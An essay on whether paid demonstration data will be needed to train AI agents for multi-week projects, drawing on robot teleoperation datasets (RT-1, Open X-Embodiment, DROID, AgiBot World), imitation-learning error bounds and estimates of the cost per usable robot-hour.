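# Robot teleoperation and self-driving data as precedents for costly demonstration data

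## What demonstration data is and why long projects lack it

Demonstration data records the actions someone took to do a task, as well as the result. Machine-learning researchers use it to train systems that act, such as robot arms, self-driving cars and, more recently, AI agents, which are language models that operate a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. The first language models were trained on text that people had already put on the web for their own reasons. No comparable store of robot movements existed, so robotics laboratories had to make one, and self-driving companies sent out cars with sensors and paid drivers. AI agents may now face the same shortage for projects that take a person several weeks. If so, someone may have to pay people to record such projects from beginning to end, and the experience of robotics and self-driving is the closest thing to evidence on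 how that would go.

### Recordings and finished work

A software team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that also holds every saved change. A reader can learn from it what the program does and roughly the order in which it was built. But the repository leaves out much of what running a project involves, such as an approach that an engineer tried for three days and discarded without saving, a week spent waiting for another team, or a lunch at which the plan changed.

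*Process vs. Product*, a GPT-4-era post on the blog Am I Stronger Yet, complains that language models train on finished stories and working code, without the editing or debugging that came before. For example, a textbook author might realise in the middle of a chapter that the explanation depends on an idea planned for later in the book. The author then goes back and revises the outline, but the printed book doesn't show the revision. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes completed artifacts, which supply knowledge and examples, from interaction records, which contain observations, actions and their results. A record of one attempt at a task from start to finish is called a trajectory or, in robotics, an episode.

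Even a recording can leave out most of the work. Am I Stronger Yet describes a Google coding tool that learned from the sequence of edits the company's programmers made while writing code, whereas other assistants learned from finished code. Starting from a blank file, the model wrote a working skeleton and then added functions one at a time, changing earlier lines where a new function needed it, as a programmer would. But the log recorded only edits, so it didn't show when a programmer thought for five minutes, looked something up or ran the program to see what it did.

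Asking people afterwards how they did the work is a poor substitute for recording it. In *Automation’s appetite for human traces*, an essay on companies that collect records of expert work, Oderinwale notes that written procedures tend to be retrospective and incomplete, and that experts lose detail when they reconstruct their own judgement to explain it. Whoever designs the recording also has to choose a level of detail, because a log of every keystroke is mostly noise and a list of milestones leaves out the decisions.

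### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to use a demonstration is behavioural cloning: training a model to predict the action that the demonstrator took in each situation. The newsletter Construction Physics explains the robot version with a person who moves a set of controls to make a pair of robot arms pour water from a pitcher into a glass. This is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task in real time while a computer records its motions and camera images. Training then goes through the recording moment by moment:

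1. The model receives the position of the arms and the camera images at one moment.
2. It predicts the next movement, for instance as a set of joint angles.
3. The training program compares the prediction with the movement that the person made.
4. It adjusts the model to shrink the difference, and moves on to another moment.

An office clerk might be asked to copy the month's sales figures into a slide deck while software records the screen and every click. One total looks wrong, so the clerk opens last month's file to check. The model's input is the request, the screen and everything the clerk has done so far, and the answer it has to predict is "open last month's file". The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate office software, describes training a model this way, to predict recorded responses from the request and the context available at the moment of decision. The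 team keeps only long trajectories whose final result passes an automatic check, and looks at whether later actions use earlier findings, since a long recording isn't necessarily coherent.

### Compounding error

Behavioural cloning suffers from compounding error, which matters more the longer the task. The recordings cover only situations that the demonstrator got into. Once the model acts for itself, its actions determine what comes next, and a small slip can lead to a situation that no recording covers, such as the pitcher being a few centimetres too far left, or the wrong month's file being open and half edited. The model errs more often in these situations, which takes it further off course.

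Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad it can get: the guaranteed limit on the model's shortfall grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result compactly. Write T for the number of steps in the task, and ε for the chance that the model picks a wrong action in a situation of the kind the expert meets. Write J for the expected total cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

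J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

At each of a task's T steps, there is a chance of about ε that the model makes its first mistake. In the worst case, every remaining step then goes wrong, so a first mistake can lose up to T steps. Over T steps, this gives an expected loss of at most T²ε. If ε is one in a thousand, the bound for a 100-step task is 10 steps. For a 1,000-step task it is 1,000 steps, so it no longer rules out losing the entire task. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected loss over those 1,000 steps would be one step.

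Some problems do reach this bound, though many tasks are more forgiving. For those, Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation):

1. The expert performs the task, and a model trains on the recordings.
2. The model attempts the task and ends up wherever its own mistakes lead.
3. For every situation that the model reached, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken there.
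4. These answers join the earlier data, and a new model trains on the whole collection. The cycle repeats, and the researchers keep the version that does best on a validation test.

They tested it on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and it beat earlier methods on both. The guarantee now has the form J(expert) + uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single model on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss over the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small and the loss grows in proportion to T, but if one mistake spoils everything after it, u can be as large as T and the loss can again grow with the square of T.

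Neither half of this remedy suits month-long projects. A bad choice of database in the first week may take weeks to undo, which makes u large. Labeling is also slower, because an engineer would have to read three weeks of an agent's half-finished work before saying what should happen next, whereas a driver can tell at a glance that the kart should steer left.

The gap between the model's payoff and the expert's does not always grow with the square of T. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reanalyses plain behavioural cloning with a different way of scoring the model in training. The older analysis counted wrong predictions, while this one uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the model uses the same parameters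 at every step and is flexible enough to represent the expert. Then the gap grows only in proportion to T when every step carries its own payoff, and it need not grow at all when the total payoff has a fixed range, as in a project scored once at the end. In the paper's tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap didn't grow with length, but the results for generating text were messier. If experts vary what they do, as people running projects certainly do, the gap can again grow with the square of T unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above.

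These results count whole trajectories, regardless of length, but the cost of data depends on the hours recorded. In the best case, a developer needs as many recordings of month-long projects as of day-long ones. Each month-long project takes about twenty working days, so the recorded hours increase twentyfold. In the worst case, the number of recordings grows with the square of their length, so the hours grow with the cube, a factor of 8,000. That figure comes from worst-case problems and is unsuitable for budgeting. The twentyfold increase is harder to avoid, unless fewer long recordings turn out to be enough.

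### The argument for a slowdown

A long-horizon agent is an AI system meant to carry out work that takes a person days, weeks or months. Researchers measure progress towards such agents by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The usual rate is 50%, and Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, which put the figure at about two hours in late 2025 (newer models have left that well behind), warns that the tasks a model can do reliably are much shorter. Commissioned data is data that exists because a developer paid for it, as opposed to data left over from some other activity. With those terms, the worry about long projects runs as follows:

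1. Web text came free. Developers paid to collect and clean it, but nobody had to pay the writers to write it.
2. Records of people doing multi-week work are scarce.
3. Developers who want agents to do such work must therefore commission the records.
4. Commissioning behaviour is slow and expensive.
5. So the progress of agents will slow once tasks run past about a day.

The claim about web text is the best supported. Construction Physics reports that GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist.

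Many people who build agents say that demonstrations of long projects are scarce. In *daVinci-Agency*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) call the lack of training data with authentic long dependencies the core bottleneck for long-horizon work. They say that human annotation gives more faithful data, but its cost makes it hard to scale. Oderinwale makes the same point about procedural data in general, which nobody can scrape from the internet in bulk.

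Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025), by the same writer as the posts on process and on projects, gives the standard worry about having agents learn from practice alone, without demonstrations. Each attempt ends in success or failure and so yields roughly one bit of learning, which is tolerable when attempts last minutes but amounts to only one bit a month on month-long projects. This estimate is too pessimistic, since a developer can run thousands of attempts at once and an agent may need far less time than a person. Still, it explains why a recording with a correct action at every step looks attractive.

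The forecasters who expect very fast progress also expect someone to buy the recordings. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional laboratory in January 2027 is paying billions of dollars for people to record themselves solving long-horizon tasks. It also uses synthetic data and constant reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and its progress does not slow. A person can therefore accept that developers will commission expensive data and still reject the conclusion that this will slow progress, because a large AI company may be able to afford it.

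### Who doubts that developers must buy

Jiang and colleagues aim to avoid buying demonstration data. They take chains of up to five related pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program that other programmers review before accepting) from nine large software projects. An AI model redoes the work in order, building each stage on its own earlier code, and a second use of the same model compares the result with what the human programmers wrote. The recorded actions are therefore the model's, although the goals and reference code come from people. Training on only 239 of these trajectories, which averaged 116 tool calls each, raised the model GLM-4.6's score on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, by 47% relative to its starting score.

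Several other groups have also done without human recordings:

| Work | What supplied the tasks | What supplied the actions | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong* | Published machine-learning papers to reproduce | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Thousands |
| *WorkBorne* (2026) | Real work files | Kimi K3 | 15,485 |
| *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) | Professional problems, rebuilt as practice environments | An automated pipeline | 2,852 |

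The smallest of the counted collections improved results on 12 benchmarks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that longer supervision makes agents more reliable, but with diminishing returns. As supervision gets longer, agents go from giving up too early to recovering from mistakes, and eventually to carrying on when they should stop. This makes it doubtful that ever longer recordings are worth their price.

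There is a precedent for avoiding this kind of expense. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), one influential experiment on mathematical reasoning needed 800,000 human judgements of individual steps to train its grading model. Nearly all the later methods the survey covers in this line of work try to get equally dense feedback without human labels.

This is good evidence that developers don't have to buy demonstrations for tasks of the lengths tested, but those lengths are modest. *WorkBorne* counts a trajectory as long-horizon once it passes 30 assistant turns, and the median is 32. Liu and colleagues use much longer tasks, which can run for more than 12 hours, but they had to cut practice runs short and lengthen the time limit in stages. Their model also scored below its teacher on the paper-reproduction test, 62.6 against 69.8. Methods that keep only good attempts need a model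 that sometimes succeeds and a way to detect success, and both may be missing for a month-long project. However, each new model can be a better teacher for the next, so the task length at which these methods stop working may keep increasing.

Month-long recordings may also teach nothing new. The blog Second Thoughts quotes an unpublished forecast in which an agent that can plan, break up tasks and notice its mistakes completes longer and longer projects by reusing those skills. The blog's author, who helped build the product that became Google Docs, disagrees. The first version took three people about four months of fixing problems as they arose. Work at a later company took roughly 100 person-years and required long-range planning and a feel for recurring faults that the earlier work had never taught him. A reader who does language-model research replied that typical projects in that field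 last three to four months and split up rather easily. Both rely on anecdotes from their own careers, and the answer probably differs by trade.

### Two earlier shortages

The claim that demonstration data is scarce is fairly well supported for multi-week work, but it is less certain that scarcity will lead developers to buy it. Robot teleoperation and self-driving are useful precedents because developers in both fields paid for demonstration data at scale for years. Three quantities from each field are relevant to the argument.

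One measure of demonstration data is cost per usable hour. A usable hour is an hour of recording that passes quality checks and can go into training, and yield is the number of usable hours produced by an hour or day of collection. As Construction Physics understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data ends up useful. If each hour of collection yields half a usable hour, a usable hour costs twice the quoted hourly price.

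Calendar time is a separate constraint from cost, because spending more doesn't always shorten it. A developer can hire a thousand people to record month-long projects at once, but the first recording still takes a month, and each time the developer corrects the way they record, new recordings take another month.

The data may have finally come from sources other than paid demonstrations. Robot developers can use egocentric video, which is first-person footage from a camera worn by someone doing the task. It is cheaper than teleoperation but leaves an embodiment gap, the difference between the body that made the recording and the robot that must learn from it. Companies with machines already in use can turn to fleet logging, the recording of behaviour from vehicles, robots or computers that are running for another purpose. Much of this is done in the hope of creating a data flywheel, in which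 deployed systems produce data that improves them, and the improvement leads to more deployment and more data. Starting one requires a product good enough to deploy. Construction Physics finds that very few AI-controlled robots do real work so far, and those tend to repeat the same motions in the same surroundings, so their data is less useful than the number of hours recorded would suggest.

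## Google's robot fleet and the pooled laboratory datasets

Because so few robots did commercial work, roboticists had little to gain from logging it. The early large datasets came from laboratories that ran robots purely to produce data, and one of the first needed almost no human labour.

### The arm farm

In 2016 a team at Google set up a group of robot arms to practise picking up household and office objects from bins. People came to call the setup the arm farm. According to *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), between 6 and 14 robots at a time made about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months. Staff only changed the objects in the bins and turned the system on.

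The arms moved at random at first and picked something up on 10% to 30% of attempts, depending on the objects. A computer judged whether each attempt had succeeded, without human help. One check used the gripper's position, because fingers that stop more than a centimetre short of closing are probably holding something. The team trained a network on the results and used it to choose the movements for about half of the dataset, updating it four times during collection.

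The arms generated this data by practising, without human demonstrations. This worked because random movements succeed fairly often at grasping, and a machine can detect when they do. Random movements would almost never fetch a bag of crisps from a closed drawer, so a robot starting from scratch would have almost no successes to learn from.

### RT-1

Google collected human demonstrations for skills like that. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes about 130,000 demonstrations that operators recorded over 17 months with a fleet of 13 robots, each with one arm, a two-fingered gripper and a mobile base. The operators worked in "robot classrooms", partial copies of an office kitchen. At the start of an episode, a robot drove itself to its station and told the operator how to rearrange the counter and which task to demonstrate, such as placing a water bottle upright. Software had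 chosen both instructions. The operator stood within sight of the robot and steered it with two virtual-reality remotes.

If all 13 robots ran throughout, each produced about 590 demonstrations a month, or fewer than 30 per working day. On the arm farm, each robot made somewhere between 29,000 and 67,000 attempts a month. Collection clearly becomes much slower once a person has to steer, even though many of the arm farm's attempts failed and a blind grab is simpler than moving a can next to a bowl. The team measured that a person does one of the demonstrated tasks in two to four seconds. Even if teleoperation stretched that to half a minute, 30 demonstrations would fill only 15 minutes of a robot's day. The rest presumably went to rearranging counters, repairs, discarded attempts, testing and idle time.

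The resulting model, also called RT-1, completed 97% of the more than 200 training tasks it was tested on. It completed 76% of tasks with instructions it had never seen, 83% of tasks with extra objects on the counter, and 59% of tasks with an unfamiliar background, such as a patterned tablecloth or a different kitchen.

The 76% is less impressive than it sounds, because the new instructions only recombined familiar verbs and objects. Of the 744 instructions in the training data, 337 had the form "move this object near that one". Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that the model couldn't produce a motion it hadn't been shown.

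The researchers also tested longer jobs, in which a separate planning system broke a request, such as clearing a table, into about ten steps for the robot to carry out in order. The robot succeeded on 67% of these requests, both in the kitchen the classrooms were modeled on and in one that looked quite different. If each step succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, a robot would complete ten in a row about 74% of the time and fifty in a row about 22% of the time. A robot can therefore be very good at the tasks in its dataset and still be unreliable at a job that takes a few minutes.

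### Variety against volume

Demonstrations were slow to collect, so the team wanted to know which kind was worth having. They retrained the model on several smaller versions of the dataset. Three kept every task but capped the number of demonstrations per task at 200, 100 or 50. Another dropped the quarter of tasks with the fewest demonstrations, which removed only 3% of the data.

| Training data | Familiar tasks | All generalisation tests | New instructions | Clutter | New backgrounds |
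|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 73% | 76% | 83% | 59% |
| All tasks, 51% of the data | 71% | 50% | 52% | 39% | 59% |
| All tasks, 37% of the data | 55% | 46% | 57% | 35% | 47% |
| All tasks, 22% of the data | 59% | 29% | 14% | 31% | 41% |
| 75% of the tasks, 97% of the data | 86% | 54% | 67% | 42% | 53% |

Removing a quarter of the tasks, or roughly 4,000 demonstrations, hurt generalisation about as much as removing half of the data, or about 64,000. A demonstration of a rare task was therefore worth more than ten demonstrations of common ones. Brohan and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quantity.

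I would be wary of stating it that broadly.

On familiar tasks, removing half of the data hurt performance more than removing the rarer tasks. The team also tested only one narrowed dataset, and the tests were small. The test of new instructions had only 21 of them, so a single success moves the score by about five points. This may be why the model with 37% of the data beat the one with 51% on that test.

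Brohan and colleagues also trained models on data from simulation and from another make of robot. Adding 518,000 simulated attempts at picking up objects that the real robots had never handled raised real-world success with those objects from 23% to 87%. They also used 209,000 successful grasps by Kuka arms, which had learned to empty bins by reinforcement learning. A model trained on the Kuka data alone scored 0% on Google's mobile robots. Adding the Kuka data to the mobile robots' own demonstrations raised their success at bin-picking from 22% to 39%, but lowered their success on their usual tasks by two percentage points.

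### Open X-Embodiment

By 2023 many laboratories had small datasets of their own. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman et al., 2023), a collaboration between 21 institutions, pooled 60 of these datasets from 34 laboratories. The combined collection has more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot. Since the recordings already existed, most of the work was converting them to a common format.

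To test whether the pooled data helped, the researchers retrained two Google models on the part they had at the time, which covered nine kinds of robot arm. The models were RT-1, which has 35 million parameters, and RT-2, which has 55 billion and had already learned from text and images on the web. The researchers called the retrained versions RT-1-X and RT-2-X, and ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

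Pooling helped laboratories with little data the most. On five small datasets, RT-1-X, which was trained on the pooled data, had an average success rate 50% higher than that of the models the laboratories had built for their own robots, and it did better on four of the five. For robots that already had plenty of data, pooling made this small model worse. On Google's own robot, success fell from 92% for RT-1 to 73% for RT-1-X. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, meaning that the model was too small to fit such a mixture of data.

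"Open X-Embodiment" reports that the larger RT-2-X improved on RT-1 in these data-rich settings, but the scores are mixed. RT-2-X scored higher on a WidowX arm at Stanford (50% against 40%), the same on one at Berkeley (30% each) and one point lower on Google's robot (91% against 92%).

Better evidence for pooling comes from tests in which the researchers asked Google's robot to do tasks that appeared only in the WidowX robot's recordings. RT-2, trained on the Google robot's data, completed 27.3% of them, and RT-2-X, trained on the pool, completed 75.8%. When the researchers removed the WidowX dataset from the pool and trained again, the score dropped to 42.8%, which shows that much of the gain came from the other robot's data. On unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, however, pooling made no difference (62% for RT-2 and 61% for RT-2-X), probably because the model had already learned about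 those from web data.

### DROID

Pooling can't supply places that nobody has recorded. The million-odd trajectories in Open X-Embodiment came from only about 300 scenes, where a scene is a distinct workspace such as one corner of a kitchen. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *DROID*, set out to fix this with a new dataset. Thirteen institutions in North America, Asia and Europe built 18 copies of the same rig, a single Franka arm on a wheeled desk with three cameras, which an operator steers with the controllers of a virtual-reality headset. A recording session went as follows:

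1. The collector wheeled the robot to a new scene, preferably a cluttered one with several things to do.
2. He or she positioned the cameras and calibrated them with a checkerboard.
3. The collector typed in every task that the scene allowed, and software picked one at random for each episode. This kept people from recording only the easy ones.
4. From time to time the software asked for a change, such as different lighting or a nudge to the desk.
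5. After up to 100 trajectories, or about 20 minutes of recording, the collector moved on.

In 12 months, 50 collectors recorded 76,000 successful trajectories, or 350 hours, from 564 scenes in 52 buildings. They marked roughly 16,000 more as failures, about 17% of everything they recorded. The team also released the failures.

The 350 usable hours work out to seven per collector and about 19 per robot for the year, given 50 collectors and 18 robots. At 20 minutes a session, that is about 1,050 sessions, or 21 per collector, which is fewer than two a month. The collectors must have spent most of the year doing something else. These low figures are better read as the output of a network of academic laboratories that fit data collection around their research than as a measure of how fast a person can record. A company with full-time operators should collect far more hours per person and per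 robot.

DROID was nonetheless useful. The researchers chose six tasks, from closing a waffle maker to cooking lentils, and recorded 50 to 150 demonstrations of each. They trained one model on those demonstrations alone, one on an equal mixture with DROID, and one on an equal mixture with a curated part of Open X-Embodiment. The model trained with DROID beat the next best by 22 percentage points under familiar conditions and by 17 points when the researchers changed the objects or added clutter. Every test took place on a DROID rig, which gave that model an advantage.

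Khazatsky and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of variety than the one for RT-1, changing only the number of scenes. They compared 7,362 trajectories from 20 scenes with 7,362 drawn at random from the whole dataset. The more varied set did better under changed conditions.

Recording a similar variety of long projects would take far more hours. A DROID trajectory averages about 17 seconds, so 350 hours is enough for 76,000 attempts in hundreds of places. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, so the same 350 hours would cover only two month-long projects. Even if agents need few recordings of each kind of project, covering many kinds would take a lot of hours.

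### Why pooled data disappoints

The size of a pooled dataset overstates what a model can learn from it, mostly because different robots record movement in different ways. Open X-Embodiment stores an action as seven numbers, which describe the gripper's position and rotation and whether it is open. If the first number is 0.2, it could be a point to move to on one robot, a distance to travel on a second, and a speed on a third. O'Neill and colleagues also did not align the directions, so "forward" for one arm might be "sideways" for another. They warn that the same numbers may produce very different motions on different robots, and the model has to infer from the images which convention applies.

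Camera positions differ too, because the team picked one view from each dataset, but the camera might sit above the arm in one laboratory and beside it in another. Timing also causes trouble. RT-1 issues three commands a second and DROID records 15, so a single RT-1 step covers five times as much movement as a DROID step.

Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) say in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* that Open X-Embodiment is hard to use because its quality varies widely and its descriptions of tasks and action formats are unreliable.

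Some of this is specific to robots. Recordings of computer work from two companies would at least share a definition of an action, but they could still differ a great deal in quality and in how much of the work took place on screen.

### What later models kept

Developers who used the pool left out much of it. *Octo* (2024), which describes an open model for controlling several kinds of robot, used 800,000 of the roughly 1.5 million episodes then available. Its developers used rules of thumb to remove repetitive datasets or give them less weight, and to give more weight to datasets with many tasks and scenes.

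*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on part of the pool, which had by then grown to more than 70 datasets and 2 million trajectories. Its developers kept only single-arm datasets with at least one third-person camera and weighted them as Octo had, which left 970,000 trajectories. The model's success rate across 29 tasks was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, which had about eight times as many parameters. The two models also started from different vision-language models, so the gain can't be attributed to better data alone.

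OpenVLA's developers cautiously gave DROID only 10% of the training mixture. The model's accuracy in predicting DROID's actions stayed low, so they removed the dataset for the final third of training to avoid harming the finished model. The diversity that made DROID valuable probably caused the low accuracy. The developers suggest that fitting such diverse data would take a larger share of the mixture or a larger model.

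Later work supports that reading. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists DROID among the training data of several newer models, including FAST and X-VLA, both from 2025. OpenVLA's trouble with the dataset therefore doesn't show that the recordings were bad. A dataset can be worth more a year or two after its release than at first, which is a reason to pay for good recordings early.

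Rules of thumb were also a poor way to choose weights. *Re-Mix* (2024) compared three ways of mixing the datasets behind the RT-X models on two WidowX and two Franka tasks. Weights chosen by human experts beat equal weighting by 6% on average, while weights learned by an algorithm beat it by 38%. For example, the algorithm gave extra weight to a small dataset of pouring motions, which may have helped a robot learn to flip a bowl. Four tasks are not many, but the gap suggests that experts are not very good at guessing which demonstrations will be useful, a guess that anyone commissioning recordings has to make before the data exists.

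### Open data in 2026

Allshire and colleagues responded to the problems of pooling by recording a large dataset on one kind of robot, a two-armed station that costs about $8,000. Their ABC-130K, released in June 2026, holds 134,806 episodes and 3,553 hours of teleoperation across 195 tasks, about ten times as many hours as DROID. The researchers call it the largest open teleoperation dataset to date, slightly larger than AgiBot World, which has about 3,000 hours from a $30,000 robot. The claim depends on counting only teleoperation, since *RxBrain* (2026) lists a larger open collection, RealOmni-Open, with more than 13,000 hours of household tasks that people recorded with handheld grippers instead of a robot.

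At 160 hours a month, ABC-130K contains about 22 months of full-time work. Models trained on data at this scale still perform unevenly across tasks. Before settling on the public release, the team compared model designs on a private set of 7,000 hours. The model with the best average result on three tasks succeeded in 73.5% of trials at throwing bottles into a bin, 23.2% at loading a dish rack and 2% at turning mugs upright. Larger training batches improved the results, so the shortage of data was not the only limit.

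More data still helped when the team fine-tuned models for four delicate tasks, such as pulling a credit card out of a wallet. Some models had no pretraining, while others were pretrained on the 3,500 public hours or the 7,000 private ones. On every task, models pretrained on more hours did better. The researchers describe the larger set as also more diverse, so the result doesn't show whether variety or volume was responsible.

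The model trained on ABC-130K, a general dataset, never succeeded at folding a cardboard box. Operators usually have their own ways of doing a task, which makes the recordings hard to imitate, so the team recorded another 10 hours under a strict procedure. That brought performance to only 24%, and they judged it prohibitively expensive to do this for every delicate task. Instead they used DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues in which an expert corrects the model's own attempts. The robot folded boxes until it got into difficulty, and an operator then took over and finished the fold. Each round added only 1 to 1.5 hours of data. Operators were in control for about 30% of the first round and 15% of the second, and the researchers credit these corrections with getting the model to fold boxes successfully.

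Other groups now use open data in a similar way, starting with a large shared collection and then adding a small amount of data they record themselves. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) used 8.5 hours of demonstrations to train a robot to put wireless earbuds in their case. Its researchers had to record only 32 minutes of these, and the rest came from ABC-130K. *WB-WAM* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, used 1,880 hours of data from nine outside sources, including the HIW-500 dataset, and added 22 hours of data from people wearing sensors and 3.37 hours of teleoperation.

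Researchers also still pool datasets, but they inspect them more closely. *MM-ABC* (2026) audited 12 datasets one by one and converted their actions to a common form, which yielded 5,166 hours from 17 kinds of robot. The goal was a robot that moves around while it handles objects, but the robot's base actually moved in only 1,372 of those hours, about 27%.

Meanwhile, companies were building private datasets that open data has yet to match. *Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that FAST, released in January 2025, was trained on a 10,000-hour data mixture from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, nearly three times the size of ABC-130K.

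## AgiBot's data factory and the price of a robot-hour

Some companies now run teleoperation as a factory job. AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, is the easiest one for outsiders to estimate costs for, because it released a large dataset, AgiBot World, and let reporters into the building where its operators work. An hour of usable recording probably cost AgiBot between several hundred and several thousand yuan. The range is wide because nobody outside the company knows how much usable recording each robot produced in a day.

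### How the factory works

Bu, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgiBot World Colosseo*, describe a site of 4,000 square metres with full-size copies of homes, shops, restaurants, offices and industrial workstations. It had 100 two-armed robots on wheels. An operator steers one either with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers or with a motion-capture system that copies the operator's posture and fingers. Each task goes through three stages:

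1. Staff try the task out to see whether it is feasible, and write a standard for recording it.
2. Operators arrange the scene and record the task, and a first check looks for faults such as missing frames.
3. Annotators compare every episode with the standard and describe it in words.

The team also trained models on small batches of recordings to find problems early. With one model, the robot stood still for a long time before it moved, because the recordings contained too much idle time. The team changed the operators' instructions and cut the idle frames.

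Each robot needs at least one person to collect data. Ning, Jiang and colleagues (2026) visited a training ground in Zhejiang province for China Youth Daily and found a young worker beside each robot and nearly 300 collectors on staff. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Inside China's Machine, cites press visits to two other sites. One, in Shandong, had 33 collectors for 31 robots. The other, AgiBot's factory, had grown to 200 robots by May 2026, each with a collector, and some tasks needed a second person to reset the scene.

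The work is repetitive. According to the Los Angeles Times, a robot operator at Encord, a San Francisco company that sells training data, can spend eight hours making a pair of robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. After each pour he checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot and starts again. In Shandong, collectors repeat a single sequence more than a thousand times in one setting. Only accepted footage counts toward their daily quota, so a failed 30-second take adds nothing and they have to redo it.

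When the Encord operator spills, he deletes the attempt. This keeps the dataset clean but makes a model trained on it more prone to compounding error. AgiBot keeps some mistakes. If an operator drops something, picks it up and finishes the task, annotators record what went wrong and when. Such recoveries make up only about 1% of AgiBot World. A dataset that AgiBot (2026) released in September goes further, combining demonstrations with human corrections and the robots' own attempts, including 1,369 failures.

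Quotas of this kind also discourage pauses. A collector at a site in Guangzhou, where people wear cameras and sensors instead of steering robots, told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that ten-odd seconds without clear hand movement may count as invalid, even if the person was checking the product for flaws. Invalid footage lowers the collector's pay. The rule may do little harm when a robot is learning to stack shelves, but in a recording of a long project it would remove the moments when someone was deciding what to do.

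*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes a way of collecting AgiBot data that favours variety over repetition. Operators work in 22 real settings, such as supermarkets and hotels. For each episode they choose three loosely defined tasks, such as "tidy up", from a printed sheet and do them one after another, which takes about five minutes. As old tasks are retired, the operators have to propose new ones. Given what the tests on RT-1 and DROID found about variety, this is probably a better use of an operator's time than repeating the same task many times.

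### What the dataset improved

AgiBot World contains 1,001,552 trajectories totaling 2,976.4 hours, an average of 10.7 seconds each. But Bu and colleagues also say that trajectories typically last about 30 seconds, and a million of those would fill more than 8,000 hours. The smaller early release has the same discrepancy, with 92,214 trajectories in 236 hours, or about nine seconds each. Perhaps the count treats each step of a longer task as a separate trajectory, but the researchers don't explain the difference. Clip length matters for the cost because Chinese data factories usually report their output in clips, which have to be converted to hours.

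To test how useful the data was, the team pretrained one copy of RDT, an existing model for two-armed robots, on AgiBot World and another on Open X-Embodiment. Each test run scored 1 if the robot completed the task and a fraction if it completed only part of it.

| Pretraining data | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot World | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Open X-Embodiment | 0.47 | 0.38 |

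Even the 236-hour early release did better than roughly 2,000 hours of the pooled data. However, the tests covered only three tasks, all from AgiBot World, so the comparison favours AgiBot, just as DROID's tests favoured DROID.

The annotators' checks also seem to have been worth paying for. The team fine-tuned RDT on recordings of a robot wiping a table, and the version trained on checked recordings scored 0.18 higher than the one trained on unchecked recordings. The checked set was slightly larger by the team's own count (528 recordings against 482), although Bu and colleagues describe it as the smaller one. The 46 extra recordings are unlikely to explain the gain.

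They also report that performance follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about the same factor. The correlation is 0.97, but the fit appears to rest on only three dataset sizes between 9,200 and a million trajectories, and many other curves would fit three points.

Pretraining on a million general trajectories reduced the need for task-specific recordings, but for most of its tests, the team still had to fine-tune the model on high-quality demonstrations of the task being tested.

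### The cost formula

The two main costs of running a robot for a day are the operator's wages and the robot's loss of value. Dividing them by the day's yield gives the cost of a usable hour:

cost per usable hour = (wage × people per robot × shift hours + robot depreciation per day) ÷ usable hours per robot-day

The inputs in *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* are wages of 21 to 26 yuan an hour, shifts of 7.5 to 9.5 hours, and a robot cost of 281 yuan a day. The robot cost is a purchase price of 308,100 yuan spread over three years. That price is for the Kuavo, a robot made by a different company, Leju, and comes from Leju's stock-market filing. The wages look about right, since *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*, in The Standard, reports job advertisements offering around 20 yuan an hour to collectors who work without a robot.

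In June 2025 a reporter watched one station at AgiBot's factory, a mock drinks shop, record about 200 clips a day. At 10.7 seconds each, they come to 36 minutes, or 0.59 hours, of usable data. At the lowest wage and shortest shift, the operator costs about 158 yuan a day (21 yuan an hour for 7.5 hours) and the robot adds 281 yuan. The total of 439 yuan works out to about 740 yuan per usable hour. The highest wage and longest shift give about 890 yuan.

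An executive told the same reporter that the whole factory had recorded over a million clips since it opened in September 2024. That averages about 3,700 clips a day over nine months, or 37 clips (6.6 minutes of recording) for each of 100 robots.

| | Busy station | Factory average |
|---|---|---|
| Clips per robot-day | 200 | 37 |
| Usable minutes per robot-day | 36 | 6.6 |
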